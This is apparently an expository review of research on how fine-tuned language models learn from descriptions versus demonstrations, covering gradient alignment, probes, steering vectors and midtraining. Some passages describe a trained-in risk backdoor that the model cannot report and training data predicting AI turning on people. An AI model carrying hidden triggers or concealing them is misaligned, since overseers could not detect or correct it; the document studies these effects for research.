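The dot product d · q is positive if the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, and learning the definition then also lowers the loss on the question, without any training on the question. If the dot product is zero, learning the definition doesn't change that loss, to this approximation, and if it is negative, learning the definition raises it. According to the *gradient-alignment hypothesis*, the first stage moves the model to parameters where this dot product is larger for definitions with the reliable tag.

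Ordinary training has some tendency to produce this alignment. Suppose the model trains on the definition and then on the question. The first step slightly changes the gradient for the second, from q to about q − ηAd, where A is the matrix of second derivatives of Q. If the steps come in the other order, the second gradient is about d − ηBq, where B is the corresponding matrix for D. Averaged over the two orders, the total change in the parameters is

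−η(d + q) + ½η²(Ad + Bq)

The first part lowers both losses in the usual way. The second contains Ad + Bq, which is the gradient of d · q, so it pushes the parameters towards greater alignment between d and q. The push is weak because it depends on the square of the step size, and it applies whether or not the definition is true. But when the definition is false, alignment is harmful because each step on the definition pushes the answers in the wrong direction. After the first stage, gradients should therefore be better aligned for definitions with the reliable tag. New definitions with that tag may then share some of this alignment.

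The researchers tested part of this by measuring the gradients after the first stage, before the model had seen any of the new definitions. The gradient for a definition was better aligned with the gradient for its questions when the definition had the reliable tag. This held whether they measured alignment by the dot product or by cosine similarity, which ignores the gradients' length. The finding is real but close to a restatement of the original effect, because by the formula above, a larger dot product just means that a small step on the definition helps more with the question. It does not show why training produced that difference.

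The evidence here is mixed. Earlier theoretical work suggests that training in small batches favors parameters at which gradients from different examples vary little. The squared distance between gradients, a natural measure of this variation, was no smaller for new definitions with the reliable tag, and possibly larger. The team thinks this is because the gradients for those definitions were longer. That may well be right, and it doesn't affect the formula for the question loss, but the theory about variation still lacks direct support in the case that matters most.

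The same theory predicts a weaker effect with larger batches, because each update combines more examples and so updates differ less from one another. The effect did shrink as the batch size grew, and it nearly disappeared when a batch contained all the data. But accuracy also fell for every group, so the larger batches may simply have made the model learn less. The team concludes that gradient alignment is part of the mechanism but doesn't know what causes the alignment.

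Researchers can at least find parameters from which a model learns unusually well. In *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025) deliberately looked for them by training a one-billion-parameter model so that a single training step on a passage would affect its answers as much as having the passage in the prompt. On reading-comprehension questions, one step on the passage gave 47% accuracy before this training and 59% after it, compared with 88% when the passage was in the prompt. These figures come from a version that trained on correct answers, but training on the model's own prompted answers gave very similar results.

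Zhang and colleagues first familiarized the model with the question format, so that familiarity is unlikely to explain the improvement. They also found that a simple change to the starting parameters (a rank-1 update to the weight matrices) worked as well as an unrestricted one. This makes it slightly more plausible that ordinary training could find a similar change by accident. However, their procedure explicitly rewarded the model for learning well from the next step, and the first stage of the alias experiment did not.

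### Storing a definition and finding it again

Alternatively, the model might learn equally well from both kinds of definition but use only one, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues call *selective retrieval*. During the first stage, the model might store definitions with different tags slightly differently. Looking up the reliable ones helps it predict the answers, so it learns to do this more often. It then stores new definitions with the reliable tag in the same way as the earlier reliable ones, so the same lookup finds them. This is compatible with gradient alignment, which concerns why training would favor such an arrangement, not how the parameters implement it.

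If the model looks up the tag when it answers a question, its internal activity should reveal which tag the definition had. The researchers tested this with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict information from a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on some aliases and tested them on others. When definitions had the usual order (tag, alias, name), the probes could not identify which tag an alias had, or even whether it had a definition. The probes succeeded when the alias came before the tag.

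The difference makes sense because a model that predicts each word from earlier ones learns to produce the tag from the alias only when the tag follows the alias. But the effect on later learning appeared with both orders, so it probably doesn't require the model to work out an alias's tag before answering.

The team therefore proposes a refined version, in which the model always retrieves from the place where it stores reliable definitions and gets random noise if nothing is there. They consider this plausible but don't see why the probes failed to distinguish noise from a real definition. The failed probes are also limited evidence, because the information could be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

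A model can retain readable information about how it learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a Llama model on similar alias data for six sets of people, one set after another. Linear probes could distinguish aliases in the first set from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, although no training text mentioned when the model would see it. A model trained further to report which of two stages an alias came from was right about 80% of the time on aliases left out of that further training. After 30 passes through all six sets mixed together, the probes were still about 63% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

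This makes the failure to find the tags more informative, since probes on this sort of data can detect subtle traces of training. But *Fresh in memory* doesn't establish whether the model uses such traces when it answers ordinary questions. The timing of the definitions also can't explain the effect of the tags, because new definitions with both tags appeared in the same stage.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues list the lack of a conclusive explanation as the main limitation of the original tag experiment. They also consider a simpler interpretation, that one tag comes to mean roughly "this is true" and the other "this is false". They find it insightful but doubt that anyone would have predicted the results from it, since the training loss doesn't reward the model for applying those meanings to new definitions. In a related test, they used "is" and "is not" as the tags and skipped the first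 stage. The model made more use of "is" statements than of "is not" statements on naming questions, but not on questions about things like the country where a person lived, so knowing what the words mean was apparently not enough to produce the whole effect.

### Demonstrations as evidence about a description

*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) uses a Bayesian approach to analyze what a model *should* do with descriptions and demonstrations in a prompt when a description may be wrong. The paper does not study fine-tuning, but it gives a precise sense in which demonstrations can make a description more useful.

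A description in their model is either about the right task, with probability p, or irrelevant. They call p its *reliability*. Before seeing any demonstrations, an ideal predictor should therefore combine two possibilities:

p × (tasks that fit the description) + (1 − p) × (tasks in general)

Each demonstration changes the odds that the description is relevant. If the odds start at 1 to 1, and each of two independent demonstrations is ten times as likely if the description is relevant as if it isn't, the odds rise to 100 to 1. The predictor should rely on the description much more heavily, even though the description's wording hasn't changed.

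Nguyen and colleagues work out the consequences for a numerical task in which the predictor must estimate d unknown numbers. Each number has variance τ₀² if there is no description, and τ² around the value in the description if the description is relevant. Without demonstrations, the lowest possible expected squared error is

d[(1 − p²)τ₀² + p²τ²]

Making the description more specific reduces τ² but can't remove the first term. With five unknowns, τ₀² = 10 and p = 0.9, the error can't fall below 9.5, however specific the description is. The error would be 50 with no description, and almost zero with a very specific description that was certain to be relevant.

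They also measure a description's value by the number of demonstrations that would reduce the error by the same amount. In this example, a very specific description with τ = 0.1 is worth about 106 demonstrations if it is certainly relevant, but only 4.7 if there is a 10% chance that it isn't. When the prompt already contains 100 demonstrations, adding the description with uncertain relevance is worth another 83.5. By then the demonstrations have usually shown that the description is relevant, so the predictor can use its detail.

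Unlike in the link account, the demonstrations here show the *same* task that the description is about, whereas Oryx's French replies are not direct evidence about Pangolin. They become evidence only if the descriptions of Oryx and Pangolin share a source or some other sign of reliability. Suppose all descriptions from a source have the same unknown chance of being right, and every value of that chance is equally likely at first. The probability that the next description is right then rises from 1/2 to 4/5 after three accurate descriptions, or falls to 1/5 after three false ones.

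Imran and colleagues interpret implicit meta-learning in much this way, as a model inferring the reliability of a source from its training data. This is an appealing explanation of why the reliable tag beat the unreliable one. But the simple calculation puts a source with no record at 1/2, between the reliable and unreliable sources, so the new tag's success on naming questions is as hard to explain under this interpretation as under the link account.

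Training can teach a model how much to rely on descriptions in general. Nguyen and colleagues trained small Transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on many numerical tasks, with descriptions that were relevant 100%, 99% or 90% of the time. When the prompt had no demonstrations, the networks relied on a new description about as much as their training data justified. Those trained at 90% gave descriptions a weight of about 0.88 even when every description in the test was relevant. This resembles the lesson that Oryx would need to teach about Pangolin, since the networks learned about reliability from other tasks. However, they didn't have to remember the description, because it was always in the prompt. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they placed definitions in the prompt next to the questions. The model continued to rely on definitions that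 resembled the reliable ones and to ignore the others.

Current language models don't make this kind of inference well when they answer immediately. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues gave models a few demonstrations and a description that they said had a 10% chance of being wrong. To an ideal predictor, the description would be worth 5.0 extra demonstrations. It would be worth only 0.3 to an otherwise ideal predictor that ignored what the demonstrations showed about the description's relevance. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the ideal predictor with reasoning enabled, but without it they got only about 1 extra demonstration's worth of value from the description. A fine-tuned model answering directly as Pangolin might still do better, because training on many examples can teach it how much weight to give the description, as it did for the small Transformers.

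## The view that demonstrations teach only the task format

Oryx's French replies could help the model answer as Pangolin without teaching it anything about descriptions. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 just continue the text they are given. After training on 300 sentences about Pangolin, such a model might already favor German as Pangolin's language, yet respond to the test prompt by writing another sentence about Pangolin. A few dozen examples of chatbots answering questions could fix this, whatever rules those chatbots followed and whether or not any text described those rules.

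Nobody seems to have defended this view for the exact setup in which some rules are described and others are demonstrated. Berglund and colleagues added demonstrations with the link account in mind, and this view is an alternative explanation of their results. Support for it comes from studies of *instruction tuning* (fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and good responses) and from a study of what fine-tuning changes inside a model.

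### What counts as format

"Format" could mean the shape of the prompt and answer, such as a question in quotation marks followed by a chatbot's name and a short reply. A model could learn this from data with no descriptions, and ordinary question-and-answer pairs should teach much of it. Learning the format in this sense therefore doesn't even partly link a rule's description to the behavior it describes.

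"Task format" could also mean the cue to answer as a named character, such as Pangolin. If the demonstrations teach only that a reply should follow the name, they still teach only the form of the response. If they teach the model to draw on whatever it knows about the speaker, they connect Pangolin's name to stored information about Pangolin, which is part of linking a description to behavior. But the model may already have this skill, because interviews and plays are common in ordinary training text, and what people say in them tends to fit what other texts say about them.

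In its broadest sense, "task format" means switching from describing rules to following them. A model that has learned to do this in general has learned most of what the link account claims, so the two accounts then disagree only about how it learned. Under the link account, the model learns this only if Oryx's replies match Oryx's description, while under the format account, replies from a chatbot that no text describes would work just as well. This difference can be tested, which is more useful than arguing over whether to call the switch a "format".

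In every version of this view, the model still has to learn something from the descriptions. Oryx's demonstrations contain no German and no calling codes, so the model must get those from the descriptions of Pangolin and Aardvark. The format account is therefore close to the description-only account, but adds that the model must first learn to reply.

### Instruction tuning with the instructions stripped out

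The best-known evidence is a few years old and concerns small models. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) fine-tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on 756 tasks from the second version of Natural Instructions and tested it on 119 others. Each prompt normally contained a task definition, one or two worked examples and an input.

One experiment removed nearly all the meaning from the definitions. For example, one classification task asked the model to pick the sentence that made a short story incoherent, by answering 1 or 2. Its definition became "Label: 1. Label: 2." Tasks without a fixed set of answers had their definitions deleted. Models trained and tested with these stripped definitions did almost as well as models with the full ones. The results were similar for LLaMA-7B, whose accuracy on classification tasks was 4% before tuning, 59% after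 tuning with full definitions, and 57% with stripped ones.

In another experiment, the worked examples in the training prompts had the right format but wrong answers. This made almost no difference when the model trained on 50 or fewer inputs per task. With 200 inputs per task, correct examples worked slightly better.

Training on a single input per task raised the share of valid answers on classification tasks from 27% to 97%, and accuracy from 13% to 43%. Choosing at random among the allowed answers would give 42.6% accuracy, so the early improvement was about what a model would get by learning only to give an allowed answer. With 200 inputs per task, accuracy reached 52%, so further training taught more than the answer format.

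Badly formatted answers can also hide an ability. T0, another instruction-tuned model, scored 34% on the same classification tasks, worse than guessing, because about a third of its answers weren't valid. When Kung and Peng forced it to choose an allowed answer, it scored 51%. Similarly, a model that has understood Pangolin's description might fail the chatbot test because it answers in the wrong format.

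The experiment with stripped definitions shows that definitions add little when the prompt also contains worked examples, from which the model could often infer the task. It does not establish that models ignore definitions. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA already tuned on a wide range of requests, did depend on them. Without further training, its score on tasks that required free writing, measured as overlap with a reference answer, fell from 44 to 35 out of 100 when definitions were removed from the test prompts. Kung and Peng also cite a concurrent study by Yin and colleagues, in which models did as well or better with most of a definition deleted, but only if the part that stated what the user wanted remained.

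There is a bigger obstacle to applying this result to Pangolin. The random guesser scored 42.6% only because it chose from the allowed answers, which the stripped definitions also listed. The chatbot test prompts don't list "positive" and "negative" as Narwhal's allowed answers, and a model can't learn them from Oryx's French replies. For Raccoon and Aardvark, a model that had learned only to give a short answer would almost never be right. Learning the format couldn't supply the answer, though it could help the model give one that a description had already made more likely.

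*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still cites the paper to support the view that fine-tuning mostly steers a model towards a style that users prefer. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) provide only weak confirmation on larger models. They tuned Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models with up to 72 billion parameters on instructions damaged by deleting, shuffling, replacing or misspelling words. After training with all 122,806 instructions damaged, the smaller Qwen model scored 74.3% on a general knowledge test and 80.0% on school mathematics. After training on clean instructions, it scored 74.3% and 80.6%. But it had scored 74.3% and 79.9% before any tuning, so these tests could hardly show what the instructions contributed. Most of the damage also affected only a quarter of an instruction's words, which usually leaves its meaning clear.

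### Training on responses alone

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) came closest to format training with no rules at all in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned models on only the responses from 1,030 instruction-response pairs. A language model then judged the models' outputs against those of an ordinary instruction-tuned model, with a 50% win rate meaning equal quality. Llama-2-7B won 43% of these comparisons after training on responses alone, and 2% with no tuning.

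One study's explanation of how training on responses works fits the format view almost exactly. The study measured how often a model gave the correct response to an instruction a higher probability than the response to a randomly chosen instruction. Llama-2-7B did so 80% of the time before any tuning and 77% afterwards. It could already match responses to instructions, but any good response was less likely than some other kind of text. Training on responses made good responses more likely in general, and the model then produced the right one because it already preferred it to the others.

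The training responses didn't have to resemble the test responses. Llama-2-7B won 23% of comparisons on general requests after training only to write poems from titles, and 24% after training only on mathematics problems. Training on chess games left it at 2%, so a consistent layout is not enough by itself.

In all these tests, however, the instruction is in the prompt. A model that can already match responses to instructions it sees may not be able to act on a rule it has to remember. Hewitt and colleagues also noticed that models trained on one task keep doing it when a new prompt resembles the training prompts. A recipe request looks nothing like a poem title, but questions to Pangolin and Oryx look very similar, which may help explain why Oryx's French apparently spread to other chatbots.

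### How little a model has to learn

A more general version of the format account is the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, according to which a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in its main training, and later tuning teaches it which formats to use with people. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, make this precise by asking how much information a model needs to do a task. If θ is the trained model and T is a task, they define

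C(T at performance δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

The program can contain training examples, changes to the model's parameters or a prompt. The hypothesis is that many tasks need a very long program without the model but only a short one with it. Nobody can compute the exact minimum length, but any program that works gives an upper limit. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes gave strong results on some of the tasks tested, which included mathematics, translation and instruction following.

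150 demonstrations could therefore plausibly have a large effect. But "act on the description of whichever chatbot the prompt names" is also a very short instruction, and a model that followed it would have learned the lesson described in the link account. We can't tell from the amount of information which of the two lessons the model learned.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss objections to the general hypothesis by Raghavendra and colleagues and by Lambert, who point out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) likewise reports that superficial changes were enough to make a model safe and inoffensive, but left it behind a fully tuned model in mathematics and truthfulness.

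*Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) provides the best evidence that learning the format is not always enough. The study varied the number of rules while keeping the format fixed. It trained small GPT-2 models from scratch to replace one string of letters with another, with a million examples in each training set. Each input gave the rule and the text to change. Models trained on 1,000 or more different rules always succeeded with new rules, while models trained on fewer than 300 never did, even though they had thousands of examples of each rule they were trained on.

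If the models had only needed to learn the format, 300 rules would have been enough. The variety of rules also mattered, since models trained only on strings with one kind of repeating pattern scored zero on rules without that restriction, while models trained on a mix of three kinds generalized. These models had no earlier training, whereas GPT-3 had already learned German and antonyms. But in a follow-up test, the team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, which was also pretrained, to replace a word and then encrypt the replacement. With few different instructions in training, it succeeded only when the right answer was to leave the text unchanged. The format account is therefore more plausible for rules like Pangolin's than for procedures that a model must learn to carry out.

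### When fine-tuning adds a constant vector

As a language model processes each word, every layer produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*. Adding a fixed list of numbers to them, called a *steering vector*, can push the model towards a topic or style. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that fine-tuning sometimes does little more than this. They trained Gemma 3 12B with *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that leave the original weights unchanged, on four tasks from earlier research:

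- *Risky or safe behavior.* The model learns to choose consistently between risky and safe options, then has to report whether it is inclined to take risks.
- *Risk backdoor.* It learns to choose risky options only when a trigger is present, then has to report that it has such a trigger.
- *Locations.* It learns distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities, then has to name the city.
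- *Functions.* It learns inputs and outputs of a numerical function with a meaningless name, then has to describe the function.

For every task except the backdoor, the team recorded what a single-layer adapter added to the activations on 20 words of a training example and 20 words of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of the 40 vectors lay along the same line. Using this shared direction as a steering vector, without the adapter, reproduced some of the adapter's effect, but less reliably. Steering vectors trained from scratch did as well as or better than adapters on the same three tasks.

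Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already has an internal representation of a concept such as caution and uses it in many situations. Fine-tuning finds a vector that activates this representation, so behavior changes in all those situations at once. In support of this, they found that the words the safe-behavior vector most directly promoted included "cautious" and words in several languages for lowering or reducing.

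The same mechanism could help Pangolin. Suppose the demonstrations add a vector v to the activations h just before the model chooses the start of its reply. The model gives each option w a score, u · h, where u is a fixed vector for that option, and converts the scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their total. The new score is

u · (h + v) = u · h + u · v

The last term is the same for every chatbot, so it can't contain a separate instruction for each rule. But it can make the model less likely to continue with another description. With some invented scores:

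| Option | Pangolin, before | Pangolin, after | Chatbot with no description, before | Chatbot with no description, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write another description | 4 | −1 | 4 | −1 |
| Reply in German | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Reply in English | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Probability of German** | **11%** | **71%** | **0.2%** | **4%** |

The vector is unrelated to German, yet Pangolin's accuracy rises by 60 points. The accuracy rises only because Pangolin's description had already put German ahead of English. If the score for English had started at 3, English would still have scored higher than German after the shift.

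All this is an extrapolation, because Wang and colleagues did not train models on written rules; their tasks go from examples to a description. In the location and function tasks, they also added the trained steering vectors only at the codename. A vector that turns "City 12345" into Tokyo is specific to that name, so it is not a general shift that would help with other names.

The backdoor task was the only one this account couldn't explain. Both adapters and steering vectors taught the model to take risks when the trigger was present, with almost perfect accuracy on new examples, but neither enabled it to report the trigger. Because the adapters also failed, this result doesn't show that the task needs something more complicated than a steering vector.

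It does complicate the argument in another way, because the model behaved differently with and without the trigger even though the team added the same vector in both cases. This was probably because the vector changed what the model paid attention to at the end of the prompt, since the effect disappeared when the team restored the original attention queries there. A constant vector might, in the same way, make a model look up the description of whichever chatbot the prompt names. Such a lookup would link the description to the model's behavior, so evidence that demonstrations act like a constant vector wouldn't by itself establish that they teach only the format.

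### Experiments that would isolate format

Four changes to the demonstrations would help distinguish the two accounts. All four keep the descriptions of Pangolin and the other held-out chatbots the same and omit the thinking line from the demonstrations. The predictions are about how much better the model follows held-out rules than a model trained with no demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Format account | Link account |
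|---|---|---|
| Of rules that no text describes | Same improvement as with described rules | Little or none |
| That contradict their descriptions | Same improvement as with truthful ones | None, or a decline |
| In a different format from the test | Smaller improvement the more the formats differ | Most of the improvement remains |
| Of chatbots with no special rule | Same improvement, if the examples teach the right kind of reply | Little or none |

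The condition with undescribed rules is the cleanest test. The experimenter would replace Oryx's descriptions with the same number of sentences about a chatbot that never appears in a demonstration, to keep the amount of text constant. The result would also show roughly how much each account explains. Suppose accuracy on held-out rules was 17% with no demonstrations, 37% with demonstrations of described rules, and 32% with demonstrations of undescribed ones. Learning the format would then account for 15 of the 20 points gained, and the match between description and behavior for the other 5.

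The closest evidence on contradictory demonstrations is the two-tag comparison by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, which favored the link account but concerned facts about people. Kung and Peng's misleading examples are less relevant because they were in the prompt, and the model was still trained to produce correct answers. It could learn to ignore the bad examples, whereas a model trained on demonstrations of Oryx speaking Italian learns to speak Italian.

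Berglund and colleagues partly ran the third condition when they varied the layout of the test prompt. But some layouts may be easier than others. A better experiment would use each layout for training in one run and for testing in another, and compare every score with that of a model given no demonstrations.

Chatbots with no special rule are the hardest to get right, because their normal English answers could push Pangolin towards English whichever account is correct. Raccoon and Aardvark would be fairer tests, because their answers are in English or just numbers. But a model trained on normal conversation might still respond to "Australia" with a remark about kangaroos.

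Apart from that change of layout, no published study seems to have run any of these conditions on held-out rules. Imran and colleagues came fairly close by giving the same demonstrations to models with and without earlier descriptions, but they demonstrated the same rule they had described. Cook and colleagues point out that earlier work hadn't isolated whether reading an instruction is enough for a model to carry out a multi-step procedure. They trained models on ordinary programming exercises before testing them on unfamiliar ciphers.

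An easier test needs no new demonstrations. It applies Hewitt and colleagues' ranking measure to a model trained only on descriptions, to see whether the model gives "Es ist sonnig" a higher probability relative to "It's sunny" after Pangolin's name than after another chatbot's. If this preference is about as strong as in a model that also saw demonstrations, the descriptions had already created it and the demonstrations mainly allowed it to show. If the preference appears only after training on demonstrations of described rules, learning to reply can't be the whole explanation.

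## The view that descriptions change behavior on their own

A strict description-only account is hard to reconcile with the chatbot experiment, where demonstrations of other rules raised accuracy from about 17% to 37%. But accuracy is a coarse measure and can miss changes in how likely a reply is. A description of Pangolin could make a German reply ten times as likely, but the score would stay at zero if English were still the usual answer.

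Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, Don't Show*, looked for these smaller changes by measuring the probabilities of two possible replies, and used descriptions that conflicted with the pattern in the demonstrations. Their motivating example was a model asked to write a weather report for London in 2050. It could copy the temperatures in the reports it had trained on, or raise them because scientific papers in its training data predict a warmer climate. In a more worrying example, all the replies a model has trained on are harmless, but its training data also includes texts predicting that AI systems will turn on people in 2028.

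### Refusing medical advice

The first experiment used Llama-2-7B-Chat, a conversational model from 2023. Its fine-tuning data included 24 short exchanges. In half of them, a user asked about a problem with a body part, such as an infected ear, and the assistant refused in a reply beginning with "Sorry". In the other half, the user asked about an object, such as a broken chair, and the assistant gave advice beginning with "Sure".

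Four more body parts and four more objects appeared only in descriptions, which Meinke and Evans made from 200 templates for each instruction. The descriptions told the assistant to answer questions about two of the body parts and two of the objects, and to refuse questions about the others. Half the descriptions therefore agreed with the demonstrated pattern and half contradicted it, so a general drift towards "Sure" or "Sorry" cancels out and only the effect of the particular descriptions remains.

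The measure compares a model trained on descriptions and demonstrations with one trained on the demonstrations alone. For each item, it is

s × [ln(P(Sure)/P(Sorry)) with descriptions − ln(P(Sure)/P(Sorry)) without them]

where s is +1 if the description tells the assistant to answer and −1 if it tells the assistant to refuse. The logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities like this is called the *log-odds*, so the measure is the change in log-odds in the direction the description calls for. It is positive if the description worked and zero if it did nothing.

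The model learned the pattern well from the demonstrations alone. Its median probability of "Sure" was 89% for new objects and 1% for new body parts. Adding the descriptions shifted the log-odds by an average of 0.58 over 20 training runs (95% confidence interval ±0.36).

Meinke and Evans say that this 0.58 increase in log-odds raises the probability of "Sure" from 1% to 3%, but their arithmetic is wrong. The increase multiplies the odds by e^0.58, or about 1.79, which raises them from 1 to 99 to about 1.79 to 99, a probability of 1.8%. Even the top of the confidence interval gives only 2.5%. The same shift would have a larger effect on an undecided model, raising the probability from 50% to 64%. The descriptions had a real effect, but the assistant in this task would still have refused almost every question about a hip or an elbow.

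### Adding proof that descriptions are accurate

In a third version of the data, Meinke and Evans added 200 accurate descriptions of the body parts and objects in the demonstrations. The demonstrations stayed the same, but now they confirmed some of the descriptions. The link account predicts a larger shift, because the model now has a reason to learn that descriptions predict behavior. The format account predicts no increase, since the demonstrations had already taught everything they could.

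The shift was 0.42 (±0.36), slightly smaller than before. The two intervals overlap heavily, so the smaller shift isn't evidence that accurate descriptions did harm, but it doesn't rule out a benefit either. If the two sets of runs were independent, the interval for the difference would go from about −0.67 to +0.35, and a gain of 0.35 would be more than half of the original effect.

This comparison is close to the experiment with undescribed rules that would best distinguish the link and format accounts. However, its demonstrations include many examples of both advice and refusal, so a description only has to attach a new item to a familiar behavior. The comparison tests transfer to new subjects, like Heron in the chatbot example, not to a held-out rule.

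The second experiment tested the same question but had a different result. The models learned to write profiles of teachers for prompts such as "Teacher from Spain:", and each profile began with "Male" or "Female". In half of the runs, 80% of the teachers from European countries in the 300 demonstrations were men and 80% of those from African countries were women. The other half reversed this pattern. Six countries, two each from Europe, Africa and Asia, appeared only in descriptions. The descriptions stated that nearly all teachers were women in one country of each pair and that nearly all were men in the other.

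Meinke and Evans used the GPT-3 family and two Llama 2 models, with eight training runs for each. These are the average shifts in log-odds:

| Model | Descriptions of undemonstrated countries only | With accurate descriptions of demonstrated countries added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 0.4 billion parameters | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 0.52 | 0.64 |
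| Llama 2, 7 billion | 1.46 | 1.61 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.99 | 1.12 |

All six models improved with the extra descriptions, by 0.2 on average. That supports the link account, and Meinke and Evans think it agrees with Krasheninnikov and colleagues. But on average, about three quarters of the final effect appeared without the extra descriptions. The extra descriptions also gave the models more text of the same kind to learn from, which could have helped whether or not it matched the demonstrations. A better control would have added the same number of descriptions, but of countries that appeared nowhere else.

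The two tasks suggest that confirming some descriptions has a modest effect on how much a model uses others, at least when the behavior is already familiar. Most of the descriptions' effect was present without that confirmation. But both tasks always included demonstrations in the test format, so neither shows what descriptions can do without any demonstrations.

### More than matching words

A model could produce these results without connecting a description's meaning to anything. If "Italy" and "female" keep appearing together in the training data, "Italy" in the prompt may make "Female" more likely by association. Meinke and Evans partly dealt with this in the original data by writing half the descriptions as denials, such as that almost no teachers in a country are men. They then changed the task in several ways to break up the matching words. The results for the largest GPT-3 model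 and the smaller Llama 2 model, without the extra accurate descriptions, were as follows:

| Version of the teacher task | GPT-3, 175 billion | Llama 2, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 1.46 |
| Prompt names the capital city instead of the country | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Descriptions name only large cities, prompt names the country | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Descriptions use "men" and "women", never "male" or "female" | 0.35 | 1.06 |
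| Profile gives the teacher's name before the gender | Not run | 0.87 |

Every shift stayed positive, and nearly all were statistically significant. The version with the name first is especially useful because the model has to indicate a gender by choosing a name like Giulia or Marco, neither of which appears in the descriptions. Meinke and Evans sampled 1,000 profiles per country for this version. The model sometimes repeated a description instead of writing a profile, but more than 90% of its outputs contained a gender.

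These results rule out the simplest kind of word matching. But every change weakened the effect, and the changes that replaced countries with cities weakened it most for Llama 2. An association between related ideas, such as Rome, Italy and women, could still produce the effect after any of these changes.

The denials may also have made the measured effect too small. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work by Mayne and colleagues on models that fail to learn negations from their training documents. If the 2023 models had the same weakness, a good share of their descriptions trained them toward the wrong behavior.

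### Weather reports and model size

A third task was closer to the London example. The largest GPT-3 model was trained on weather reports for January to October, in which the chance of rain rose steadily in half of the runs and fell steadily in the other half. Descriptions stated that one of the two remaining months was almost always sunny and the other almost always rainy. The shift was 0.34 (±0.17), enough to raise a 20% chance of rain to 26%, a conversion that Meinke and Evans get right this time.

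The shift was almost the same, 0.33 (±0.24), when rainy and sunny months alternated. But when the alternation was between even and odd years, the shift was −0.01 (±0.22), or 0.00 (±0.20) with accurate descriptions of the demonstrated years. One difference is that the model extended the alternating pattern to new years but not to the two missing months. Descriptions may have more influence when the demonstrations don't settle how to handle a case. However, the years experiment had only four runs, and in the medical task a description had some effect even against a pattern the model had learned very well.

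Model size mattered little. In the teacher task, the largest GPT-3 model has over 400 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its shift was less than twice as large. Both Llama 2 models had bigger shifts than any GPT-3 model, and the smaller of the two shifted more. A newer version of the largest GPT-3 model did no better than the old one. Meinke and Evans had expected larger models to rely more on descriptions, because accuracy rose steeply with size in the chatbot experiment.

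The two findings are compatible. Log-odds can show a slight preference even when the model would almost never act on it, while the chatbot test counts only correct replies. Most of the chatbot rules also required more skill than writing "Female".

If Llama-2-7B would otherwise have made 20% of a country's teachers women, its shift of 1.46 would raise the share to about 52%. Following the description fully would raise it to roughly 90%. Meinke and Evans describe the effect overall as "small in absolute terms", which is fair for GPT-3 and for medical advice but understates the effect for this model.

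### Descriptions that speed up later training

In the experiments so far, descriptions and demonstrations were in the same dataset. Imran and colleagues instead trained GPT-4o on the descriptions first, which gave it a head start in learning Axolotl's habit of using words that begin with vowels. Each round of the later training contained only 50 examples, and the advantage was statistically significant from the fourth round.

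The natural explanation is that the model recognized the behavior as Axolotl's and used the rest of the description to predict what later training would teach. Imran and colleagues tested this by asking the model for its name after each round. From the third round on, it called itself Axolotl more often than it gave either of the other two names. But it used the name most often after two rounds, and by the sixth it used it less than before the rounds began, even though the behavior had become much stronger. Perhaps the model was forgetting the descriptions while keeping the behavior they had helped it learn. Or perhaps calling itself Axolotl was a side effect, and the model learned quickly for a simpler reason, such as having trained on sentences about vowels.

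The descriptions in this experiment were also written as questions from a user and answers from an assistant. The model already knew how to hold a conversation, and the descriptions gave it more practice, so it had nothing left to learn about format from demonstrations. The experiment is therefore a fair test of what descriptions contribute, but only for one unusual behavior in one model.

### The same demonstrations after different documents

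In 2026, several groups studied *midtraining*, which here means training a model on many documents about how an AI system behaves after its main training but before it learns to follow instructions. Baines and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments with published details. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading crews to voyages and gave it two possible rules:

- *Charter.* A crew must be skilled enough for the voyage, have any required specialty and have completed fewer than three voyages that week. Four tie-breaks then decide between qualified crews, starting with the fewest voyages that year.
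- *Coin.* The cheapest crew gets the voyage.

Some models were first trained on documents about clerks who follow the Charter, some on documents about clerks who save money, and others only on unrelated text. All then went through the same instruction tuning and the same 8,192 demonstrations, in which the two rules always picked the same crew. In one demonstration, a voyage has difficulty 4 and five crews are available. Only a crew called Kest has enough skill, and its total price of 405 coins is also the lowest, so "Kest" is the right answer under either rule.

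The test used voyages on which the rules disagree. These are the shares of choices that followed the Charter:

| Model | Tokens of documents | After Charter documents | After unrelated text | After Coin documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 50 million | 12% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50 million | 65% | 22% | 12% |
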